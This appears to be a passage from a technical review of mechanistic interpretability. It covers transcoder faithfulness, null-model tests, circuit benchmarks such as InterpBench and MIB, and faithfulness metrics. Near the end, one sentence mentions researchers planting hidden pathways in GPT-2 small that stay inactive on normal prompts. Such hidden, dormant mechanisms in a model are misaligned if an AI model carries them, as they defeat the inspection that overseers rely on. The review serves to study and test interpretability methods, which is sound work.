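Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so the evidence there is indirect. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* compares both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, each trained on 100 million tokens of web text with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer version, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, whose layers were also trained jointly, the number was similar across layers. This fits the idea that early features take over the work of later ones, but it doesn't show that they skip steps. A feature that the model computes in layer 0 and only strengthens afterwards would also count once in the cross-layer version and many times in the per-layer one.

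They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model. For each graph, they calculated the share of positive contributions to the top logit that came from features up to a given layer. This share rose steadily through the model with per-layer transcoders, but with the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the positive contributions came from layers 0 and 1. The number of prompts is uncertain because it is 60 in their text and 45 in the figure caption. A larger problem is that different groups trained the two transcoders, so some of the contrast could come from differences in training. Merging repeated features would again shift contributions towards the early layers, even if the transcoder skipped nothing.

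The most specific case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer graph attributes this to two groups of late features. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the prediction comes more from general knowledge of grammar than from memory. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its "sell" features connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1 that respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere, which suggests that the model looks up a memorised phrase.

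To check whether the verb-list features were specific to the licence, the researchers generated 20 other prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Steering the features in the negative direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. This is reasonable evidence that Gemma represents something about verb form that the cross-layer transcoder doesn't show as a separate feature. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on this when it recites the licence, because steering shows only that later layers respond to a direction. The researchers concede that the cross-layer account might be correct and the extra structure an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

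### Is a skipped step an error?

One reader of an early version of this work argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1, as in the last row of the table above. The researchers liked the suggestion and thought it might relate to their unexplained finding that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised text, which should be the easiest case. But they consider faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct prediction. Two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, yet a description of how the first works would be wrong about the second.

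The disagreement matters less for anyone who plans to intervene on the model. Two circuits that give the same output for every input can still respond differently when someone changes an intermediate value, and interpretability researchers often want to predict the effect of such a change.

Another reader objected that the licence case shows only that the cross-layer transcoder missed a feature. The researchers replied that this was their point, since the loss favours missing features of this kind. Both are partly right, because a graph can be incomplete without containing a false edge. If the transcoder had missed the verb-list features, their output would be missing from the reconstruction and would appear in the error nodes of the late layers. If it had skipped them, the error nodes would be small and the graph would attribute their effects to earlier features. In the toy network the reconstruction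 is perfect, so the direct edge is clearly false. Comparing error nodes between the two licence graphs would help to show which of these happened in Gemma.

### False mechanisms within a single layer

Per-layer transcoders can invent mechanisms too, which limits their value as a standard for judging cross-layer ones. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs:

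y(i) = ReLU(x(i)) + ReLU(−x(i)).

When the inputs were random and mostly zero, the transcoder found these two features for each input. Olah then made about 5% of the training data copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on p and output p, and the ordinary features for the first three inputs shifted so they no longer activated on p. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three. The original layer treats p like any other input, so the extra feature is an artefact of the training data and the penalty.

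The extra feature also creates false connections between inputs and outputs. Suppose it computes ReLU(x(1) + x(2) + x(3) − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs. It gives the correct values, (1, 1, 1), on p. If x(1) falls to 0.7, the true outputs are (0.7, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). An analyst tracing the second output would find that it depends on the first input, although it doesn't in the original layer.

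Olah tried to prevent this by adding a term to the loss that compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their inputs:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖².

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The new term removed the memorised feature, but some ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian exactly in real models, because superposition probably adds small responses that an explanation should leave out.

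Olah also points out that a transcoder can't differ much from the original model if it has to match it after every layer, much as two sorting programs are probably the same if their memory matches after every step. Cross-layer features weaken this safeguard, because one feature can predict the results of several layers. A Jacobian term might restore some of it. In the XOR network, the second layer responds to e and h on the traced input, while a transcoder with no active second-layer features doesn't, so the term would penalise the shortcut. But it would also penalise merging repeated features, which is the purpose of a cross-layer transcoder.

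Features may also change when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on sparse autoencoders and per-layer transcoders from five model families. They used three levels of paraphrase: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words before a chosen word, and having a language model reword the full text. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. For the Gemma 2 2B transcoders, the average overlap was 0.57 at the mildest level and 0.31 at the strongest, or roughly 14 and 9 shared features out of 20. For GPT-2, the values were 0.79 and 0.54.

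These results come from a worst-case search, so they give little information about typical paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for each sentence's paraphrases, took the range of every coordinate, and searched the resulting box for the point that changed the features most. The box contains many combinations of values that no paraphrase produces. For example, if two paraphrases give (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box also contains (1, 1). Their most striking example, in which features related to biology disappear from a request about culturing a sample, also came from such a search, not from replacing "someone" with "somebody".

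Some change in the features may also be correct. Ladner and Althoff report that the underlying model's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the mildest paraphrases, and a faithful transcoder should reflect a real change in the model. A more informative test would use only actual paraphrases that leave the model's output probabilities almost unchanged. Ladner and Althoff didn't test cross-layer transcoders, so we can't tell from their results whether one kind is more stable than the other. The results suggest computing attribution graphs for several wordings of a prompt before trusting any single edge.

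### Checking a suspected shortcut

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) holds that changing something in a replacement model should have the same effect as changing it in the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by removing each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how later features responded in the original model. The influence the graphs predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, which is good evidence that the graphs are informative overall.

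Ameisen and colleagues point out that the test is much less demanding for direct edges. Removing a feature means subtracting what its decoders write, and the feature at the other end of a direct edge reads that same part of the stream. If the subtraction covers all the layers up to the second feature, the predicted change is guaranteed. In the XOR network, subtracting everything that F writes lowers i from 1 to 0, as the graph predicts, but only because the analyst has subtracted 1 from i. A better test is to subtract only what F writes in the first layer. The graph predicts that i will stay at 1, since F still writes to it directly. But in the original network, e and h fall to 0 and i falls with them, showing that the direct edge is false.

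The local replacement model also matches the original less closely as the distance between layers grows. One layer after a change, their responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the response. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so this test gives little reason to prefer either kind of transcoder.

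In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features together and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. This search makes a positive result easier to obtain, so it would be useful to repeat it with random groups of features. When features are changed one at a time, the absence of an effect is poor evidence against an edge. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most features of cross-layer transcoders had no measurable effect when removed alone. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had one.

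Comparing cross-layer and per-layer graphs for the same prompt can show where a step may be missing. The models' outputs may not reveal this, because they can be similar for both methods. In a vision model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs. If only the per-layer graph contains an intermediate feature, one of the graphs is wrong or incomplete, and an experiment on the original model is needed to determine which.

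The most direct experiment is to remove the MLP output of a layer where the cross-layer graph shows no active features. If this destroys the behaviour, the graph has probably left something out. But the result doesn't show whether the layer computes a new step or only strengthens an existing feature again, since either could be necessary. To tell them apart, the analyst also has to block the later layer's input from the earlier one while leaving everything else in place, as in path patching.

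The researchers who built the XOR network expect blocking to break a computation done in steps, but not one in which several layers maintain the same feature. The contrast may be less clear in practice, because a layer that strengthens a feature also depends on what earlier layers wrote. If an early layer writes 1 along some direction, and a later layer reads it and adds another 1 there, blocking the later layer's input lowers the total from 2 to 1, so the signal is weaker but still present. In the XOR network, blocking e and h lowers i from 1 to 0, so none of the answer remains.

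It therefore helps to check whether the later layer writes in a different direction from the one it reads. If a layer only strengthens a feature, the two directions should be nearly parallel. In the XOR network, the directions of e and h are perpendicular to that of i, so the second layer can't just be strengthening its input. The researchers treat largely perpendicular directions as unambiguous evidence of separate steps, but a model could also move the same information to a new direction without computing anything new. Perpendicular directions also don't show that the later layer uses the earlier one's output, so the blocking experiment is still necessary. A direct edge in the cross-layer graph is most likely to be false if blocking the intermediate signal removes the result completely, the two directions differ, and the intermediate feature responds to something that neither the early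 feature nor the final one represents.

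## Testing methods on networks with no circuit and on networks with a known one

Because nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 or Gemma, researchers measure how often a method goes wrong by running it on networks where they know the answer. Any circuit it finds in a network with random weights is an artefact, because training never put one there. If it misses a circuit that someone built into a network, it may well miss real ones in other networks.

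### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. If a method returns an explanation for a network known to contain no relevant mechanism, then a similar explanation of a trained network is not evidence of a mechanism.

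The paper demonstrates this on BERT, an older text-analysis transformer, after giving it random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence, and looked for a relationship between these averages and whether the review was positive. Some principal components correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons, which they expect would remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because a random network still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with which label even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

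The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure. For a claimed edge from layer 3 to layer 9, they could look like this:

- Estimation error: the edge appears with one dataset or random seed and disappears with another, or it is one of thousands that the analyst tested without correction.
- Misspecification: no explanation of the permitted form fits well. The layers might interact through the overall size of the residual stream, for instance, which an arrow between two heads can't represent.
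- Non-identifiability: a circuit with the edge and an incompatible circuit without it fit the measurements equally well.
- Mismatch between measure and claim: the analyst decodes the same property from both layers and reports that one supplies it to the other.

Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparison with random networks catches many cases where a measure does not support the claim based on it. Neither method resolves non-identifiability, where two different circuits explain the same results, because both circuits could easily score better than anything found in a random network.

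To make the comparison, an analyst runs the same method on B randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With B random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100. The researchers applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 copies each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third task was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. A probe on the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings had passed through randomised layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers were about 25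 standard deviations above that baseline, but the improvement was modest. Random copies score very similarly to one another, so even a small difference from them can be highly significant.

### Choosing a null model

A randomised network is one kind of null model, a comparison case known to lack the claimed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others, which differ in how much of the trained network they preserve. The table shows how they apply to the edge from head 3.0 to head 7.9 in the IOI circuit.

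| Null model | What it preserves | What follows if the edge scores just as highly |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | The score needs no training at all |
| Layer 3 re-initialised | Everything learned in the other layers | The score doesn't depend on what head 3.0 learned |
| Output of 3.0 rotated at random | The lengths of its outputs and the angles between them | The score doesn't depend on which directions 7.9 reads |
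| Checkpoint from before the model could do the task | What the model had learned by then | The edge isn't enough for the behaviour |
| Prompts or labels shuffled | The trained network and its activations | The score has nothing to do with the task |

A null model is informative only if it disrupts what the score measures. A network with random weights can't do the IOI task, so cutting any of its edges barely changes the logit difference. Almost any edge in the trained model will look strong by comparison, including one that matters only because the intervention put the model in an unnatural state. Full randomisation is therefore a better check on scores from weights, similarity or probing than on the effects of interventions. Even for scores from weights, it can be too lenient, because trained heads overlap more than random ones whether or not they communicate.

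Rotation, by contrast, leaves the CKA between two layers unchanged, because CKA depends only on how each layer's activations relate to one another. A high score after rotation would therefore not be evidence for or against the edge. But a direct connection depends on 7.9 reading the particular directions that 3.0 writes, so rotation is a good control for it and takes much less compute than retraining.

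Re-initialising a layer between the two heads could help show whether that layer relays the signal. But if the edge disappeared, the result would be ambiguous, because head 7.9 would also be receiving input unlike any in its training. An edge that already exists in an early checkpoint isn't necessarily an artefact either. The model may have learned it for another purpose, or the component that uses it may form later, as when previous-token heads form before induction heads.

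### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The best-known result of this kind concerns features, which are the endpoints of many proposed edges. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. For two of these, they replaced each weight matrix with random values of the same mean and variance, keeping the trained embeddings in one. The third was the model before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

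A language model wrote an explanation of what activates each feature. Given that explanation and examples with certain tokens marked, it then judged whether the marked tokens really activate the feature. These judgements gave each feature a score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores for the trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9b overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Several measures of how well the autoencoders reconstruct activations were also similar between the two versions.

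One reason may be that the text already consists of sparse features. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists the few features present and D gives their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are present along new directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. In toy experiments, random MLPs also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

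They did find a difference when they used entropy to measure how many distinct tokens activate each feature. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. Features in the random models mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens at every layer.

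Other results are more favourable to autoencoders. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which similar scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and they saw a larger gap in their own smallest models. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs because its concepts tend to be rare and to match particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork may be common. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have learned something from training.

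This limits what feature labels can show about a long-range edge. A random transformer also carries each token's embedding forward in its residual stream, so autoencoders at layers 3 and 9 could both find a feature for the word "bank". The two features would have sensible labels and activate together, and an analyst could easily draw an edge between them. Running the whole pipeline on a random copy of the network would show how many such edges to expect when nothing has been learned.

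### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Random comparisons can also be made within a trained model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits this way. All come from small models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests themselves apply to any circuit. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score better than the other on about half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points.
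- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: cutting any edge of the circuit should matter more than cutting most irrelevant edges. To get irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and cut one of its new edges, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. An edge fails if there is significant evidence that it doesn't exceed 90% of them.

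| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (later years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python comment, passes the minimality test in the paper's main results but fails it in the appendix. The caption of the main results also reverses the meaning of the ticks, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.

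Passing a test is weaker evidence than it seems, because it means only that the test found no significant problem. With less data, problems are harder to detect and more circuits pass. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.67, but the dataset had only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real problem. Failing the equivalence test can also mean little, because the test considers how often the circuit beats the full model but not by how much. The IOI circuit did so on 24% of prompts and the induction circuit on 3%. A circuit that was very slightly worse on every prompt would fail.

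Two looser tests compare the circuit with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their faithfulness is very unlikely to be luck. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But for IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from altered prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore not a reliable measure of its importance.

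A faithful circuit can contain many edges that contribute nothing measurable. Shi and colleagues could cut about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's without making either less faithful. An edge can also pass the minimality test without contributing much. In the docstring model, cutting the random edges used for comparison changed almost nothing, so an edge needed only a tiny effect to pass.

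### A permutation test on four edges

For the independence test, Shi and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts and checked how often the shuffled scores were as closely related to the remaining model's scores as the unshuffled scores were. An analyst can test individual edges in the same way. Suppose four long-range edges might carry a signal that a name has been repeated. The analyst cuts each edge on five prompts with a repeated name and five without, and records how far the later head's attention shifts, in percentage points. The numbers below are invented to make the counting easy.

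| Edge | Shifts with a repeated name | Shifts without | Sum with | Splits with at least this sum | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 35 | 1 | 0.004 |
| B | 9, 8, 7, 5, 3 | 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 32 | 7 | 0.028 |
| C | 9, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 7, 5, 3, 1, 0 | 29 | 28 | 0.111 |
| D | 9, 7, 5, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 4, 3, 0 | 24 | 106 | 0.421 |

If an edge had nothing to do with repetition, all 252 ways of splitting its ten values into two groups of five would be equally likely. For edge B, one split gives a sum of 35, one gives 34, two give 33 and three give 32. Seven splits therefore give a sum at least as high as the real split does, so p = 7/252 = 0.028.

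Edge B would be significant at the 5% level if it were the only edge tested. But with four independent edges that have no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is up to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and only edge A passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false edges among those reported. It compares the second-smallest p-value with 2 × 0.05/4 = 0.025, so edge B narrowly fails this too.

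The number of prompts limits how many edges one can test. With five prompts of each kind, no p-value can be lower than 1/252, so with 13 or more edges, no edge could pass the Bonferroni correction. Testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would require at least 11 prompts of each kind, even for an edge that separates the two kinds perfectly. If the prompts come in matched pairs, the analyst should swap values only within pairs. Five pairs allow 32 arrangements, so even edge A would have a p-value of 0.031 and fail.

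The calculation also assumes that the analyst chose the edges before seeing these prompts. Picking the four strongest of several thousand edges and testing them on the same data would make every p-value too small. Edge A responds to repetition, but the test doesn't show that the connection is direct or that the model's answer depends on it.

Under the same correction, an analyst comparing the trained model with random networks would need about 650,000 randomised copies to reach the Bonferroni threshold for 32,491 edges. Comparing the trained model's edges with the strongest edge in each copy, much as Gröger and colleagues did for pairs of layers, takes far less computation. With 20 copies, an edge stronger than any edge in the copies has a corrected p-value of 0.048.

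### Compiled transformers and InterpBench

Null models measure how often a method finds edges that aren't there. To measure how often it finds real ones, researchers need a network with a known circuit. One example is the hand-built XOR network that exposed the shortcuts of cross-layer transcoders. Tracr is a more general tool that compiles programs written in RASP, a small language, into transformer weights, so whoever writes the program knows what each component does.

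Both compiled circuits that Shi and colleagues tested passed all three strict tests. This was partly guaranteed, because a compiled circuit gives exactly the same output as its full model, so there were no differences for the equivalence test to count. Compiled networks are also unusually easy to analyse. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that compiled networks have no superposition and that most of their weights and activations are zero. A method that reads connections from weights would therefore not be tested against the interference that produces false edges in ordinary models.

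Gupta and colleagues made their test networks more realistic by training them with gradient descent to implement a given circuit. Their benchmark contains 86 such networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Each training step combines several requirements:

1. Run the known program on one input, but replace one intermediate value with its value on a second input.
2. Make the same replacement in the network, at the component assigned to hold that value, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
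3. Replace the output of a component outside the circuit, and penalise the network if its answer changes.
4. Penalise wrong answers on ordinary runs.

Earlier training methods lacked the third requirement. If the program computes 3x + 2, a network could hold that value in the assigned component while two other components write x and −x. Those two cancel, so the answer is always right, even after replacements in the assigned component. Replacing either of the two alone changes the answer, so the third requirement rules this network out.

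Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed both kinds of replacement on every validation example. This is strong evidence about which components matter, but slightly weaker evidence about the edges between them, because the training loss, as they describe it, involves changing only one outside component at a time. In principle, an assigned component could send its signal to three outside components that pass on whatever value most of them hold. Changing any one of the three would not change the answer, so the benchmark would list a direct edge even though the signal passes through the outside components.

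On these 16 networks, ACDC clearly did better (p ≈ 0.0004) than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over components. EAP with integrated gradients was competitive with ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. The networks' weights are much more like those of ordinary networks than compiled weights are, and the effects of ablating the components that ACDC rejects are also closer to those in ordinary networks. But each network performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues note that it therefore has too few features to show superposition. It also has no other tasks competing for the same heads. Both differences make false long-range edges less likely than in a language model.

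### Known edges and faithful outputs in MIB

*MIB*, a later benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), lets researchers compare how well a method finds the right edges with how well it reproduces the right outputs. They trained one network, using InterpBench's approach, to implement the simplified IOI circuit. The network has six layers, four heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Because they know which edges belong to the circuit, they can calculate the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

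For four ordinary models, including GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, the true circuits are unknown. There, they keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, replace the rest with activations from altered prompts, and calculate

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component has been replaced. The distance from the model is the area between f and 1 as the share of edges grows, so 0 is best. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would score about 0.75.

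| Method | Ranking of known edges | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Trained mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

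The distances are for the IOI task. Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but the worst ranking of known edges. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is very slow, and that patching edges one at a time can't predict the effect of removing many together. Neither explanation fully accounts for the score of 0.28. A random ranking would score about 0.5, so 0.28 means that true edges usually ranked below false ones. Some true edges may have large negative effects, which would put them at the bottom of the ranking, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

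The information flow routes method connects two components when the earlier one's output closely resembles the later one's input. The residual stream can produce this similarity even when the components don't communicate. The method ranked the known edges as well as one version of EAP-IG did, but its circuits in GPT-2 small were far less faithful. Its IOI circuits in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were less faithful than random ones. Similarity may be a fair guide in a small network trained for one task but a poor one in a model whose residual stream carries much other information.

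Small differences in the first column are weak evidence because they come from a single network, and random scores averaged 0.44 over three runs instead of the expected 0.5. Plain EAP also did well on this network but poorly on InterpBench's 16 main networks, so how well a method performs depends on which known circuits it is tested on.

The distance measure is useful for comparing methods, but it gives almost no evidence about whether one particular edge between distant layers is real. Nine tenths of the range it covers consists of circuits with more than 10% of the edges, which is more than 3,000 edges in GPT-2 small, so a single false edge would hardly change the result.

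*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, found that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Both steps probably reduce estimation error, but methods that share a bias will agree on the same false edge. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that such benchmarks test whether a circuit has been located correctly, not whether an analyst has correctly explained what its parts do. It builds a benchmark for explanations on top of InterpBench, where the role of each part is known.

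### Weight-sparse transformers

Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero avoid some of this artificiality, because they learn from ordinary training data and nobody chooses their circuits in advance. They are also a weaker positive control, because researchers still have to find each circuit by pruning and check it by reading the few remaining connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, pruning gave circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing a circuit's components severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

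Long-range edges are easier to check in a sparse model because most virtual weights are exactly zero. Suppose one neuron writes to 4 of the residual stream's 1,000 channels and a later neuron reads from 4. If the channels were chosen at random, the two neurons would share a channel only about 1.6% of the time. In an ordinary model, nearly every pair overlaps. A method that draws an edge for every nonzero virtual weight could therefore do well in the sparse model and produce mostly artefacts in the ordinary one.

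There is some direct evidence that success in sparse models doesn't transfer to dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models, including the ordinary Pythia-70m.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes linking a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges", linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. Training makes the combined model predict text well whichever mixture of sparse and dense layers it uses. This ties the sparse model to the dense one at many points, much as a per-layer transcoder is tied to each MLP. But two layers can produce interchangeable outputs by different steps, so an edge found in the sparse model is only a hypothesis about the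 dense one and has to be tested by intervening on the dense model.

A more demanding positive control would be to plant a known long-range connection in an ordinary language model and see which methods recover it. Liu and Chen built hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, which suggests that this is practical, but they designed those pathways to stay inactive on normal prompts. A positive control would need a connection that the model relies on and that shares the residual stream with all the model's other connections.

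## When several different circuits pass the same tests

In an ordinary language model, where nobody knows the true circuit, researchers test whether a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour, whether it leaves anything out and whether it contains anything unnecessary. Several circuits with few edges in common often score well on all three tests. An edge between distant layers may then appear in one acceptable circuit but not in another, and researchers cannot use the scores to choose between them.

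### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual faithfulness score, which the MIB benchmark uses, is (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty). Suppose the logit difference averages 4 in the full model, 3 when only the circuit is left intact and 1 when everything is ablated (the empty circuit). The score is then (3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.67. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio for the IOI circuit, circuit / full model, which would give 3/4 = 0.75.

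The score can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore report both the distance from the model and a performance ratio, which is the area under the curve of scores across circuit sizes. A score of 1.3 counts as an error of 0.3 in the distance, but as better than 1 in the performance ratio. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that the performance ratio favours methods that find helpful components, while the distance favours methods that find any component with a strong effect, including a harmful one.

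A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. One test is to remove the circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task. If it can, the circuit has left something out. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a test of completeness, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls the same measurement necessity. A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed. Researchers often report only the share of edges that a circuit keeps, which shows that the circuit is small but not that every edge is needed.

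Redundancy can make completeness and minimality conflict. Suppose heads X and Y each add 2 to the logit difference, and the model answers correctly whenever the total is positive. A circuit with only X gets every answer right but is incomplete, because Y can do the task without X. A circuit with both heads is complete but not minimal, because removing either one leaves every answer correct. If the analyst measures the logit difference instead of accuracy, X alone scores 2/4 = 0.5, and a circuit needs both heads to score 1.

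### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices behind any such test:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in an altered one;
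- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same methodological choices. These choices still affect every score, though the studies themselves are now mainly of historical interest. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the circuit's task. For example, replacing components with their averages preserves whatever is the same on every prompt, so the circuit doesn't need the parts that handle general grammar. If the components are replaced with zeros instead, the circuit has to include those parts too.

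The choice of ablation can have a very large effect. When Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on the IOI task with a single threshold, the circuits averaged 353 edges if the removed edges carried values from altered prompts and 2,195 if they carried zeros. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the same sets of edges to a partial circuit in Pythia-1.4b under three kinds of ablation. The extra edges raised accuracy by 0.76 with values from altered prompts, by 0.14 with averages and by 0.004 with zeros.

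Testing components instead of edges also inflates scores. If a circuit contains the edge from head 7.9 to head 9.9, an edge-level test preserves only what 7.9 sends to 9.9, while a component-level test preserves what it sends to every later component. Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit by its edges but tested whole heads. In Pythia-1.4b, one partial circuit had an accuracy of about 0.12 at the edge level, and keeping all the outgoing edges of its components raised this by 0.85. A good component-level score is therefore almost no evidence for a particular long-range edge. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the MIB benchmark accounts for this in its measure of circuit size by counting a component as all of its outgoing edges.

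Averaging can hide a circuit's errors, just as it can hide the effect of a single edge. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, the circuit's are 2 and 4, and the empty circuit's are both zero. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a perfect score of 1, while averaging the two prompts' ratios gives 1.4. The circuit is off by 1 on both prompts, which is a third of the model's average logit difference.

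### Every explanation of a very small network

Even when all these choices are fixed, more than one circuit can pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. When they ran each possible subnetwork of it on its own, 85 got every answer right.

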